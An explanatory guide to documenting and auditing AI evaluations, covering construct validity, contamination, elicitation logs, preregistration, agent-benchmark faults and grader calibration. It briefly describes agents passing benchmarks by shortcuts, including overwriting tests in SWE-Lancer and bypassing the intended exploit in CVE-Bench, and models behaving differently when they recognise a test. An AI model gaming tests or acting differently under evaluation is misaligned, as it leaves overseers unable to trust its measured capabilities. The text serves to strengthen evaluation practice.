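# Documenting and Auditing How AI Evaluations Measure

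## From a test score to a claim that others can check

An AI evaluation is a planned test that yields evidence about what an AI model or system can do or tends to do. Most evaluations produce a number, which the developer usually publishes in a model report (also called a model card or system card), its public account of the model and the tests run on it. Other people then act on that number. A hospital may buy the model because of it, or a ministry may decide that the model needs no special precautions. Few of these people could rerun the test, and many never see the questions. Documentation and audits give them grounds to trust or distrust the number.

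In a hypothetical case, a developer wants to know whether its new model could give dangerous help to someone working in a laboratory, so it asks the model 100 questions about laboratory protocols. A second language model grades the answers and marks 83 correct, for a score of 83%. The developer's frontier AI framework, its written rules for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk from its most capable models, requires stronger safeguards once a model reaches 90%. The developer therefore reports that the model is below the threshold.

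Seven questions separate the score from the threshold. Anything that turned seven right answers into wrong ones has changed the conclusion.

### The chain from construct to claim

Skill in laboratory work is the construct here, meaning the ability or tendency that an evaluation is meant to measure, as distinct from the score. It can't be measured directly, as length can with a ruler, so an evaluator has to use tasks that stand in for it. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), a critique of AI evaluation, borrows a four-step account of this process from the social sciences. The first step is a background concept, the loose idea that people have in mind ("dangerous laboratory skill"). The second is a systematised concept, an explicit definition such as "the ability to find and correct mistakes in a written protocol". The third, which depends on that definition, is the measuring instrument, here the 100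 questions with their grading rule. The fourth is the measurement, here the 83%. If a developer skips the second step, outsiders have no definition to check the questions against, so they cannot judge construct validity, the degree to which a score reflects the construct.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, describe much the same chain for benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. Their example is GSM8K, a widely used benchmark of school mathematics. Its construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, its items are word problems with short answers, and an answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches the stored one. They judge GSM8K generally valid as a test of grade-school maths, but are less comfortable with treating the same score as a measure of logical reasoning in general. They also note that models did significantly worse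 on a new set of similar questions, probably because the original questions were in the training data.

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts read 445 papers that introduced benchmarks at leading conferences up to 2024, and nearly every paper had a weakness. About 78% defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions covered contested ideas such as harmlessness. Only 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured its construct. These shares are rough because two reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately (a kappa of .524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so it offers little evidence about in-house danger tests like the invented one. A benchmark may be valid even if its makers never argued that it was, though outsiders have no way to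 tell. *The Benchmark Trap* therefore claims more than the counts support when it calls many benchmarks "largely useless" for lacking validity or evidence of it.

Even a well-defined construct has to be measured with a finite set of items. The 100 laboratory questions stand for thousands that the developer could have asked, so it matters how the developer chose them. In the review, 12.3% of benchmarks took their items solely from readily available datasets, and another 27.0% did so in part. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam taken without calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a test built from them gives little idea of how a model copes with awkward numbers. A laboratory test built from a published manual would similarly overrepresent whatever people bother to write down. It would also have a high risk of contamination, which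 occurs when test items or close copies appear in a model's training data and let the model recall answers it could not have worked out.

The evaluator then runs the test using software called a harness, which presents the items to the model, gives it tools and limits, and collects its answers. Even with good questions, problems at this stage can produce a misleading score. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) lists many of them. It was published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in which nine countries and the European Union work together on methods of testing AI. A model's safeguards may make it refuse questions that sound dangerous, and if the harness counts each refusal as a wrong answer, the score can understate what the model knows. The company that serves the model may run a compressed copy, or one that can take in less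 text. A model with internet access may look up the answers. A model may also behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test, and an evaluator cannot rule this out just because the model never mentions being tested.

The run also depends on elicitation, which means prompting, equipping or tuning a model so that a test shows what it can do. With too little elicitation, the model looks weaker than it is. But an evaluator who keeps adjusting the prompt on the same questions that produce the final score will fit the prompt to those questions. The International Network counts this among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

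The grader is whatever scores the answers. It can be a program, a person or, as in the laboratory case, another language model. Graders make errors, so they need calibration. Quality Magazine explains that in the measurement sciences, calibration means comparing an instrument's readings with a known standard to find the difference between them. Adjusting the instrument afterwards is a separate step. To calibrate the grader in the laboratory test, human experts could mark a sample of the same answers, and the developer could report how often the grader disagrees with them.

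Machine-learning researchers also use "calibration" to describe whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, for example whether answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. That is a property of the model under test and doesn't show whether the grader counted to 83 correctly. In auditing, calibration means checking the measuring instrument, which here is the grader. The draft fourth edition of ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), the standard dictionary of measurement terms, adds a chapter on sorting things into unordered categories, with its own entry for calibration. Most of the new terms come from clinical laboratories, but a grader that sorts answers into correct and incorrect does something similar.

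Even adding up the verdicts involves choices. Suppose the developer lets the model try each question five times and counts the question as solved if any attempt succeeds. The score goes up, and it now measures the model's best performance in five attempts, which may be right for a danger test but wrong for a customer-service tool. Chance also affects the score. The figure of 83 out of 100 comes from an illustration in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guidance post from Canada's industry department, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%.

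The last link is the claim drawn from the score. A score of 83% describes 100 graded answers. Concluding from it that "the model is below our danger threshold" requires assuming that answering protocol questions goes together with being able to help someone do harm, and that 90% is a sensible threshold. The test data establish neither assumption. The International Network asks evaluators to document whether a benchmark measures the construct directly, has only a conceptual relation to it, or predicts some later outcome. A benchmark with only a conceptual relation needs support from outside the test, such as an account of how an attacker would use the model. Evaluators often leave this out. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) traces much of the confusion over validity to documentation that never defines the construct.

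Errors along this chain can raise or lower the score, and the direction matters a great deal for a danger threshold. Contamination or a lenient grader raises the score. An inflated score makes the developer look better on a public leaderboard, but in a safety test it only triggers precautions that the model may not have needed. Refusals, clumsy prompts, a degraded copy of the model or a harsh grader lower the score, and in the laboratory case seven lost answers are enough to put a model that belongs at the threshold below it. A developer that wants to avoid paying for stronger safeguards has little commercial reason to look for the lost answers.

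### Documentation, verification and audit

People use the terms for checking AI loosely, so they are worth defining. In *Assessing AI*, a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, Bogen (2025) warns that "auditing", "evaluation" and "assurance" are often used interchangeably and risk losing their meaning. In August 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* and was still inviting comment on the definitions of testing, evaluation, verification and validation.

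Documentation is the evaluator's record of what it tested, how it ran the test, and what it found. For the laboratory test, it would include the questions, the exact version of the model, the settings, every answer, and the grader's verdict on each. A developer can show the record only to an auditor instead of publishing it, but without a record, nobody can check much later.

Verification means checking whether a specific stated result or claim is true. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading AI companies, gives the example of confirming a figure for the computing power used in training. *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC, 2020), an international vocabulary for testing and certification, similarly defines verification as "confirmation of truthfulness" by means of objective evidence. Someone who carefully regrades the 100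 saved answers and also gets 83 has verified the score, but has not shown that the model is safe. ISO/IEC uses a separate term, validation, for confirming that a claim is plausible for a specific intended use. The step from "83%" to "below our danger threshold" is closer to validation, because it requires judgement about how people will use the model, which regrading the answers can't provide.

An audit is a systematic examination of claims or practices against stated criteria, ending in a reported finding. Under ISO/IEC's definition, auditors settle the requirements before they begin, so that they know what information to collect. In ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), a finding is the result of comparing the evidence with those criteria. An auditor of the laboratory test might use the developer's own framework as the criteria, and check whether the staff tested the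 version that the company released and whether they ran the test four times but reported only one run. Verifying the score could be one step in such an audit, and the auditor could find every number correct and still conclude that the developer broke its own rules. Conversely, a developer with an uncalibrated grader can pass if the framework does not require a calibrated one.

### The parties and what they stand to gain

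ISO/IEC classifies checks by the checker's relation to what is being checked. A first-party check comes from the provider, here the developer. A consultant from another firm who acts for the developer and under its control is also carrying out a first-party check. A second-party check comes from someone with a user's interest, such as a company that plans to buy the model. A third-party check comes from a person or body independent of the provider and with no user's interest.

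Standards disagree on where regulators fit in this scheme. ISO/IEC lists regulators who protect consumers among its second-party examples, whereas ISO's auditing guidelines class audits by regulatory authorities as third-party. The simplest solution is to use "third party" for any person or body outside the developer with no stake in the result, and to label regulators separately as "regulators".

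In the laboratory case, the developer's own evaluation team knows the model best and can see everything. But it works for the company that would have to pay for stronger safeguards, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on such teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to keep a release on schedule. The developer may also hire outside evaluators to run some of the tests. It can often influence when they test, what they test and what they publish, so whether they count as a third party depends on their contract, which the public rarely sees.

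Government institutes test models too. Brundage and colleagues credit the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST, with finding safety problems before release, which developers then fixed. Defense One (2026) describes a voluntary NIST programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, that tests models on blind data, beginning with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. Withholding the data from developers guards against contamination. Academics build many of the benchmarks and also critique them, as in the review of 445 papers. Auditors examine claims and practices against criteria, and regulators decide what a developer must record, publish or submit to an audit.

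The readers of the reports are the most varied group and mostly the least equipped to check what they read. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announces a draft guide for evaluators, gives as examples business decision-makers, procurement specialists and the engineers who build models into other products. Investors and insurers also read the reports.

One of these readers, a procurement officer, might see the developer's statement that the model scored 83%, below the 90% threshold. The statement may be true, but Brundage and colleagues observe that public information about a model rarely includes the precise conditions of a test, or whether the developer softened or withheld an unwelcome result. The officer has not seen the questions, does not know how often the grader is wrong, and cannot tell whether anyone outside the company has examined the test.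 What would the officer need to see, and from whom, to reasonably believe the claim?

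## Recording what was tested and under what conditions

The procurement officer first needs a record that the evaluator kept while planning and running the test. The total score doesn't show many of the decisions that affect it, such as which copy of the model answered, how long it could reason, and how missing answers were handled. An evaluator who tries to reconstruct these decisions a month later will probably get some wrong.

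Two official bodies published guidance in 2026 on what to record about an evaluation. In January NIST released a voluntary draft, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (AI 800-2), and took comments until 31 March. No final version appears to have been published by early December. In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its own document, which builds on NIST's draft and covers elicitation in more depth. It is the Network's first best-practice guidance, according to the UK AI Security Institute's post *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

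Both deal with automated tests, which are graded by a program or another model. The International Network wrote mainly for outside evaluators who run benchmarks that someone else built. It leaves out several kinds of test, including uplift studies, which measure how much a model improves a person's ability to do a task compared with, say, an internet search. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a separate draft on uplift studies, has been open for comment since 24 November. It may matter more for the laboratory case, because the developer worries most about what a person could do with the model's help.

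### The decision, the construct and the metric

The record starts with the decision that the result will inform. For the laboratory test, this could be one sentence: "We will use the score to decide whether the model needs the stronger safeguards that our framework requires at 90%." For that decision, the test has to be accurate near 90%, a score that is too low does more harm than one that is too high, and comparisons with rival models are irrelevant.

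The next item to record is the construct, the ability the test is meant to measure. Smith reported in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026) that NIST wants evaluators to state both this ability and the intended use of the measurement. The International Network asks for an operational definition, a list of what the test excludes, and separate measurement of any sub-skills. For example, "finding and correcting mistakes in a written protocol" involves two sub-skills. A model could be excellent at spotting mistakes and poor at fixing them, and a single total would hide the difference. The exclusions are at least as informative. A test of a hundred written questions doesn't cover hands-on technique, obtaining materials, or help that stretches over weeks.

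The evaluator then has to explain why this benchmark suits the construct and the decision. Automated grading makes this harder, because a team that has decided to use it tends to drift towards testing whatever software can mark. The International Network therefore wants teams to choose automation deliberately and justify that choice separately. According to Smith's summary, NIST thinks automated benchmarks work best on structured, verifiable and stable tasks and less well where a human is part of the process. Laboratory misuse involves a human, so an accurate record would describe the 100 questions as a proxy.

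Developers should also explain their choice of metric. The International Network suggests average accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk. In a test for dangerous capabilities, the worst case for the public is the model's best performance. Suppose the model has a one-in-five chance of getting each of its 17 missed questions right on any attempt. With five attempts at each, its chance of solving a given question at least once is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. It would probably solve about 11 of the 17, raising its score from 83% to about 94%. These scores fall on opposite sides of the threshold, so a reader who sees only one needs to know why the developer chose it.

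### The test items

For each batch of questions, the record should give the source, the date of writing, the language, the intended difficulty and any known errors. The International Network advises evaluators to inspect items by hand where they can, even for popular benchmarks.

Difficulty matters here because a fixed 90% threshold is meaningful only for a particular mix of easy and hard questions. A developer could keep almost any model below it by replacing ten easy questions with ten very hard ones. The opposite problem is saturation, where the leading models all score so high that the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them.

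Errors in the answer key can have the same effect. If 11 of the 100 stored answers were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score 89%, too low to trigger the safeguards however much laboratory skill it had. The record should list who checked the key, how many answers they checked and what they changed.

The language of the test questions is an easy condition to overlook. Results from English questions are weak evidence of how much a model would help in Russian or Mandarin, because its knowledge and its refusals may both differ in those languages.

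A contamination label such as "low risk" is of little use unless the record also includes whether the questions or answers have ever been public, when they appeared, when the model's training data ends, and whether anyone searched that data for them. Questions written after the training data ends are fairly safe, although a model may still answer a new question from memory if the question is based on an old published protocol. A developer can search the training data much more easily than an outsider can, so readers should wonder why if the record doesn't mention a search.

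### Writing the plan down before the run

An evaluator can write down everything described so far before the run starts, and there is a strong case for doing so. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose a protocol in which the evaluator sets the goals, designs the evaluation and draws up a project plan, then preregisters all three by filing a dated version before the run. The evaluator may change the plan afterwards but must document and justify each change.

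Recording what was tested is mainly meant to prevent selective reporting. A developer can run many benchmarks and publish only those on which its model does well, compare the model only with weaker rivals, or pick the most flattering metric after seeing the results. Carro and colleagues looked at recent system cards from some of the largest developers and found very little about why they had chosen the benchmarks they reported, or whether they had run others. When developers did give a reason, it was usually that the benchmark was popular.

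In a test of dangerous capabilities, a lower score makes the model look safer. A team that could report either 83% from single attempts or 94% from five attempts will be tempted to report 83%, and even an honest team might do so. There are always reasonable arguments for single attempts, such as cost and comparability with last year's test, and they seem more convincing once someone has seen the results. If the dated plan specified five attempts, the team can still report the single-attempt score, but it has to explain the change.

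The International Network also calls preregistration best practice, and it recommends that evaluators review and approve the planned experiments and draft reports of the results before they start setting up the model for testing. Drafting the report early makes a team decide how it would describe a score of 83% or 91% before it knows which one it will get.

It is unclear how well registering plans in advance works for AI evaluations, because the evidence that Carro and colleagues cite comes from other fields. Most jurisdictions require drug developers to register the methods and analysis plans of clinical trials in advance, and many journals and funders in psychology and physics require or encourage similar registration. The practice tends to reduce false positives. The six worked examples they offer for AI suggest that teams can follow the protocol, but can't establish that it makes reporting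 more honest. A plan kept only in a developer's own files also proves little to outsiders, since the developer could have run an undisclosed pilot first or changed the date. The plan is much stronger evidence when someone else holds a copy.

Evaluators can plan elicitation in advance, even though they can't specify the best prompt before searching for it. The plan can set which questions the team may use for tuning, how many changes it may try, and when it will stop. Carro and colleagues expect evaluators to go back and revise earlier stages. They are more worried about documentation that starts after the evaluation, because a fact sheet filled in at the end can make questionable choices look respectable.

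### The model, the settings and the failures

A product name doesn't identify a model precisely enough, because developers update models under the same name. The record needs the exact version, the provider, the date, and whatever the evaluator knows about how the provider runs the model. The International Network suggests checking for a degraded copy by comparing a few early results with published scores and investigating any large gap.

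The record should also include the settings that govern each answer. Temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is. Setting it to zero doesn't make a test exactly repeatable, because how the provider batches requests can also change the output. Reasoning effort controls how much the model works through a problem before answering, and more of it generally improves performance. A token limit caps the length of the output (tokens are the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes), and a tight limit may cut the model off before it reaches an answer it could otherwise have given.

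The record should include tools, internet access and safeguards. The International Network asks evaluators to state whether safeguards were on, justify the choice, and describe any attempt to bypass them and its effect. For the laboratory test, the natural choice would be to switch safeguards off, since the threshold concerns what the model is able to do. If that is impossible, the number of refusals becomes one of the most important figures in the record.

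The number of attempts per question deserves more attention than it usually gets. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 frontier models, in which researchers gave agents each task five times. The same agent frequently produced different outcomes on the same task under the same conditions. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time might always fail on the same 30% of tasks, or it might fail on different ones each time, and a single run can't show which. The researchers object that NIST's draft treats repeated attempts mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, and want them to be a basic requirement. Their case is good for agents that act unsupervised. For a written test with a tight budget, it may be better to pay for more questions than more attempts, and the evaluator should record which one the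 money was spent on.

These entries describe what the evaluator intended, while the logs record what happened. The International Network wants evaluators to keep the full text of the model's inputs and outputs, a separate log of the grader's work, and the identifier of the exact code version. It also wants every run tagged as debugging, tuning or final. Without the tags, nobody can tell whether a reported result came from the only final run or was the most favorable of several runs. Failed runs need an entry for the same reason. If a server crashes after 41 questions, starting again is harmless, but it could bias the result if the team had already looked at the 41 answers and disliked them.

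### The elicitation log

The record described so far could come from almost any careful laboratory, but elicitation is more specific to AI because the evaluator deliberately changes the test conditions along the way. The International Network asks evaluators to log every change, the reason for it and its effect on the results, including settings they tried and dropped.

The Network recommends dividing the questions into three non-overlapping sets so that the evaluator doesn't fit the prompt to the final questions. The evaluator uses two to five questions for open-ended exploration. Another 70–80% are for tuning, and the evaluator can try as many prompts and settings on them as the plan allows. The remaining 20–30% produce the reported score, and the evaluator doesn't look at them until tuning is over. These shares are a rule of thumb, and the tuning share can be smaller when the bank of questions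 is very large.

Under this rule, a bank of 100 questions would leave only 20 to 30 for the reported score, far too few to tell whether a model that scores close to 90% is really above or below that line. A developer that wants 100 reported answers needs a bank of roughly 400. Many teams will not have that many good questions on a specialised subject and will be tempted to tune on the final set. Teams that do this should say so in the record.

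An outsider can also use a log of this sort to check two things. The first is whether the score dropped sharply between the tuning questions and the final test, which suggests that the prompt fitted the tuning questions too closely. The second is whether each of the last few changes was still adding several points when the team stopped. If so, more tuning would probably have raised the score. The second check matters more in a danger test, because a developer that stops early saves money and gets a lower score, which makes the model look safer.

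### What agent tests add

An agent is a model that works in a loop, using tools such as a web browser or a command line until it finishes a task or runs out of budget. Its score depends on the environment it works in, and far more can go wrong with an environment than with a list of questions. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) check benchmarks for two kinds of validity. A benchmark has task validity if an agent can solve each task if and only if it has the ability being tested. It has outcome validity if the grader reports success if and only if the agent has succeeded. They applied their checklist to ten popular agent benchmarks and found that seven failed on task validity, seven on outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

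Zhu and colleagues' work on CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit real weaknesses in websites, includes a clear case of an environment changing a score. In one type of attack, the agent has to trick a website into sending a request to a forbidden server. The benchmark counted the attack as a success whenever anything contacted that server. But the agents were running on the same internal network, so they could contact it directly and skip the attack. Zhu and colleagues became suspicious because agents kept passing. When they blocked direct access, the agents' success rates fell by 10%, even though the models were the same.

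A grading fault in the same benchmark had a larger effect, inflating performance by 32.5%. The fault affected the grading of another attack, which involves inserting a command that makes a database pause, then using the delay to work out what the database contains. The benchmark searched the database log for the pause command but never checked whether the database had carried it out, so an agent could pass by putting the word almost anywhere.

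Errors can also make an agent look worse than it is. OSWorld tests agents on ordinary computer tasks, some of them on live websites. The sites changed after the benchmark came out, and 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome browser section stopped working. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered one leading open-source agent's score in that section by 28 percentage points. The broken tasks make up 28% of the section, so the agent would have lost that much only if it could otherwise have solved all of them. The estimate is therefore best read as an upper limit, but even half that loss would make a capable agent look mediocre.

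τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, includes some airline tasks that are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the airline doesn't allow anyone to change. The right response to these is to leave the booking alone, so an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o, a capable model at the time, passed 35%. A do-nothing agent is easy to run, and its score belongs in the record of any agent test.

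From cases like these, Zhu and colleagues derive a list of things to check and write down:

- the versions of the tools, and any outages or limits on how often the agent could use an outside service
- whether the harness cleared away all traces of one task before starting the next
- whether the agent could reach the answers or the grading code (in SWE-Lancer, a software benchmark, an agent could overwrite the tests and score 100% without doing any of the work)
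- whether the environment stayed frozen, and from what date
- whether an automatic solver could complete each task, which shows that the task is possible

Limits on time and tokens matter more for agents than for written questions, because an agent can keep trying until it reaches them. A score reported without these limits is hard to interpret, and a low score under tight limits is poor evidence that a model is safe.

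These measurements date from 2025, and the agents tested are well behind current ones. The same faults persist, however. *How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, December 2026), a paper on agent testing, describes incomplete graders, exploitable harnesses and contamination as still frequent in widely used benchmarks. More capable agents may make some of these problems worse, since they are presumably better at finding shortcuts the designers missed.

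### Whether the model appeared to recognise the test

When a model's reasoning includes a remark that a task looks like a test, the International Network wants evaluators to report this next to the score and discuss how it might have affected the result. The concern is that ordinary use is unlikely to include the cues that reveal a test, so behaviour that depends on them won't carry over. In the laboratory case, a model that treated the task as a possible safety test might refuse more often or answer less fully, and either would lower the score.

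A report of "no evidence of test recognition" is nearly useless unless the evaluator explains how they checked. They may have read every transcript, searched for a few phrases, or had another model scan all the transcripts. If they used a model, they should compare a sample of its findings with human readings. The record should give the number of answers in which the tested model mentioned a test, and the score with and without those answers.

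Even then the comparison is rough. Questions that sound alarming may be both harder and more obviously part of a test, so a lower score on them doesn't prove that recognizing the test caused the drop. The count is also a minimum, since nobody yet knows how to measure unspoken recognition well.

### A record for the 83% score

Here is how the developer in the laboratory case might fill in its record. The details are invented, and some are unflattering, as they would be in most honest records.

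| Entry | What the developer wrote |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether the model needs the stronger safeguards that our framework requires at 90% |
| Construct | Ability to find and correct mistakes in a written laboratory protocol |
| Left out | Hands-on skill, obtaining materials, help over several days, languages other than English |
| Link to the decision | Conceptual. Our biologists think that protocol mistakes often stop novices; we have no outside evidence |
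| Metric | Share of questions correct |
| Items | 400 short-answer questions by two staff biologists, January 2026: 5 for exploration, 295 for tuning, 100 for the final score |
| Difficulty | Graduate level, in the writers' own judgement |
| Known errors | A third biologist checked 40 of the 100 final answer keys and corrected one; nobody has checked the other 60 |
| Contamination | Questions never public; training data ends October 2025; some questions draw on published protocols |
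| Model | Release candidate 3, uncompressed, on our own servers |
| Settings | Temperature 1; high reasoning effort; 8,000 tokens per answer; no tools or internet |
| Harness | In-house, version 2.3.1; complete logs on file |
| Grader | A second language model with a marking guide; no comparison with expert markers yet |
| Safeguards | On, as in the product; we did not test a copy without them |
| Attempts | One per question. The dated plan specified five; we cut this to meet the release date |
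| Failed runs | One final run crashed after 41 questions; we discarded it unread and started again |
| Elicitation | Four prompts on the tuning questions: 71%, 78%, 84%, 82%. We used the third |
| Result | 83 correct, 10 wrong, 5 refusals, 2 answers cut off by the token limit; refusals and cut-off answers count as wrong |
| Test recognition | Phrase search, then a human reader: the model mentioned a test in 9 answers (6 correct). Of the other 91, 77 were correct |

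The procurement officer can now see that the 17 answers marked wrong include five refusals and two answers cut off by the token limit, which the headline figure did not show. If the model had answered all seven of those questions correctly, it would have scored 90% and the framework would have required the stronger safeguards. The developer could probably check whether it can in an afternoon, by putting the seven questions to a copy of the model with the safeguards off and a higher token limit.

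## Calibrating graders and human baselines

The developer admits in its record for the laboratory test that nobody has compared the grading model with expert markers. The 83 correct answers are therefore only that model's count, and a panel of biologists might have counted 78 or 88. The developer can find out how much the counts would differ by testing the grading model much as it tested the first model.

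### Testing a grader against people

The International Network asks evaluators to validate automated graders against human judgements on a representative sample. For the laboratory test, that means answers from the same model to the same kind of question. Perhaps 15 of the 100 final answers are really wrong, which is too few to estimate accurately how often the grader accepts a wrong answer. The tuning runs are more useful. The developer tried four prompts on 295 questions, which produced 1,180 graded answers, about a fifth of them wrong. A random sample of 500 should include roughly 100 wrong answers. Picking out the answers that the grader rejected would be quicker, but this distorts the error rates unless the evaluator reweights the results.

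Qualified people then label the sample without seeing the grader's verdicts, which could sway them. At least two people should label each answer, so that the evaluator can measure how well they agree. Raw agreement makes labellers look better than they are. If two biologists each mark 80% of the answers correct, they will agree on 68% by luck alone (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa removes the luck:

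kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the biologists agree on 92% of the answers, kappa is (0.92 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.75. A grader that accepted everything would agree with them 80% of the time but have a kappa of zero.

The evaluator can now estimate two error rates. Sensitivity is the share of truly correct answers that the grader accepts. Specificity is the share of truly wrong answers that it rejects. After this exercise, the grader entry in the developer's record might look like this (the details are again invented):

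| Entry | What the developer wrote |
|---|---|
| Grader | Exact model name and version; made by a different company from the tested model; temperature 0 |
| Prompt and marking guide | Version 4, on file; unchanged between calibration and the final run |
| Sample | 500 answers, drawn at random from the 1,180 tuning answers |
| Labellers | Two outside biologists with doctorates, paid by the hour, who did not see the grader's verdicts; a third settled disagreements |
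| Agreement between labellers | 92%, kappa 0.75 |
| Sensitivity | 0.95 (accepted 380 of 400 correct answers) |
| Specificity | 0.90 (rejected 90 of 100 wrong answers) |
| Subgroups | Specificity 0.94 on short answers (66 of 70), 0.80 on answers over 200 words (24 of 30) |

ISED calls for much of this, including the grader's prompt and version and the extent of human checking. The subgroup entry is easy to leave out, but it can change how a reader interprets the other entries. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), graders were about 96% accurate overall but only 62% to 66% accurate on ambiguous items. Subgroups can also be too small to support firm conclusions. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found three graders 7 to 11 points less accurate on non-English material, but the 36 such items were too few to establish the difference for any one grader.

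The record should include counts as well as percentages, because it is easy to divide by the wrong total. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), a study of unsafe answers, had two safety experts label 270 responses and reported that its grader missed 9.6% of violations. The grader missed 26 violations, which is 9.6% of all 270 responses, including the safe ones. The other published figures imply about 195 violations, so the grader missed about 13% of them. The false-alarm rate, reported as 3.7%, is also about 13% when calculated as a share of the safe responses.

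Human labellers make mistakes too. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which measures how easily attackers can get past models' safeguards, reviewers blindly relabelled the 84 responses on which the grader and the first human label disagreed, and changed 18 of the human labels. This is good practice, but relabelling only the disagreements can raise the grader's measured agreement with humans but never lower it, because it misses cases where the grader and the human made the same mistake. Evaluators should also relabel some of the responses on which the two agreed.

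Sometimes a human and a grader disagree because they are judging different things. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tested graders on answers that might contain one particular false claim. People reviewed 25 apparent false alarms from the grader, and none was clearly a false alarm. In 22, the grader had found a different, real error that the reference labels did not cover.

### Correcting the score

With the two error rates, an evaluator can work back from the grader's count to an estimate of the true one. The grader accepts most of the correct answers and a few of the wrong ones, so:

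observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

observed rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and therefore:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model graders.

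For the laboratory test, the formula gives (0.83 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.73 / 0.85, or about 86%. The grader wrongly rejected about four good answers and wrongly accepted about one bad one. Strictly, the correction applies only to the 93 answers that needed judgement, since the refusals and cut-off answers counted as wrong automatically. Correcting those 93 gives nearly 87 right answers out of 100. The model would then pass 90% if it got four of the other seven right.

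Lee and colleagues show that an imperfect grader overstates low scores and understates high ones. For this grader, the error changes direction at 67%. A model that answered 90% of the questions correctly would get a raw score of only 86.5%, and it would need to answer about 94% correctly to get a raw score of 90%. The developer applies its threshold to uncorrected scores, which in effect raises the threshold by about four points.

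Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They used GPT-4.1-mini as the grader and estimated how often each of six models won. The correction reduced the error in all six estimates. The 95% confidence intervals were 18 to 27 points wide because they included the uncertainty in the grader's estimated error rates.

Experts who are available to label answers for calibration could instead mark the test themselves. Lee and colleagues compared these two uses of expert time. None of the seven graders they tried on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough for the corrected score to beat direct human marking of the same number of answers, though GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark. In the laboratory case, direct marking was clearly the better choice. Calibrating the grader took 500 expert labels, while marking all 100 final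 answers would have taken the biologists a fifth of the work and removed the grader's error altogether. Calibration is worth the effort when a test has thousands of answers or when the developer will run it many times.

### Rare harms

The correction matters most when the thing being counted is rare. Suppose a grader checks 1,000 ordinary conversations for dangerous instructions and flags 6% of them. Here, sensitivity is the share of dangerous answers it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless answers it doesn't flag. If sensitivity is 0.80 and specificity is 0.97, the true rate is (0.06 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1), or about 3.9%. With the same sensitivity, the true rate is about 1.3% if specificity is 0.95 and zero if it is 0.94.

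A two-point change in specificity has cut the estimate by two thirds, and a small calibration sample can't detect it, because it is the difference between three and five false alarms among 100 harmless answers. There are only 60 flagged answers, so someone can read them all. About 31 will be dangerous if the false alarm rate is 3%, and about 11 if it is 5%. Dividing the number of dangerous answers found by the grader's sensitivity gives an estimate of the total, including those the grader missed.

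*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) gives similar figures for medical errors planted in the work of AI systems. The best grader's warnings would be correct only 25% of the time if 1% of cases contained a real fault, and 63% of the time if 5% did.

Some published graders are much worse than the ones in these examples. The grader in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) classified 16.4% of hazardous responses as safe and 37.9% of safe responses as hazardous. At those error rates, it would flag 38% of responses from a system that never gave a hazardous one and 84% from a system that always did. The benchmark's documentation warns against treating its absolute rates as precise. The benchmark grades systems relative to a fixed reference, which helps only if the grader makes similar mistakes on every system.

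### Known biases of language-model graders

Agreement with people on a public benchmark and giving the same verdict when asked twice are both weak reasons to choose a grader, though evaluators often rely on them. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 graders. One small model, Qwen 3 8B, had a repeatability of 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect, yet when it compared two answers, it chose the one in the same position about 69% of the time, even though each answer appeared in both positions. Performance on one benchmark was also a poor guide to performance on another. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth of the 21 on a test of human preferences and second to last on a test of objective correctness.

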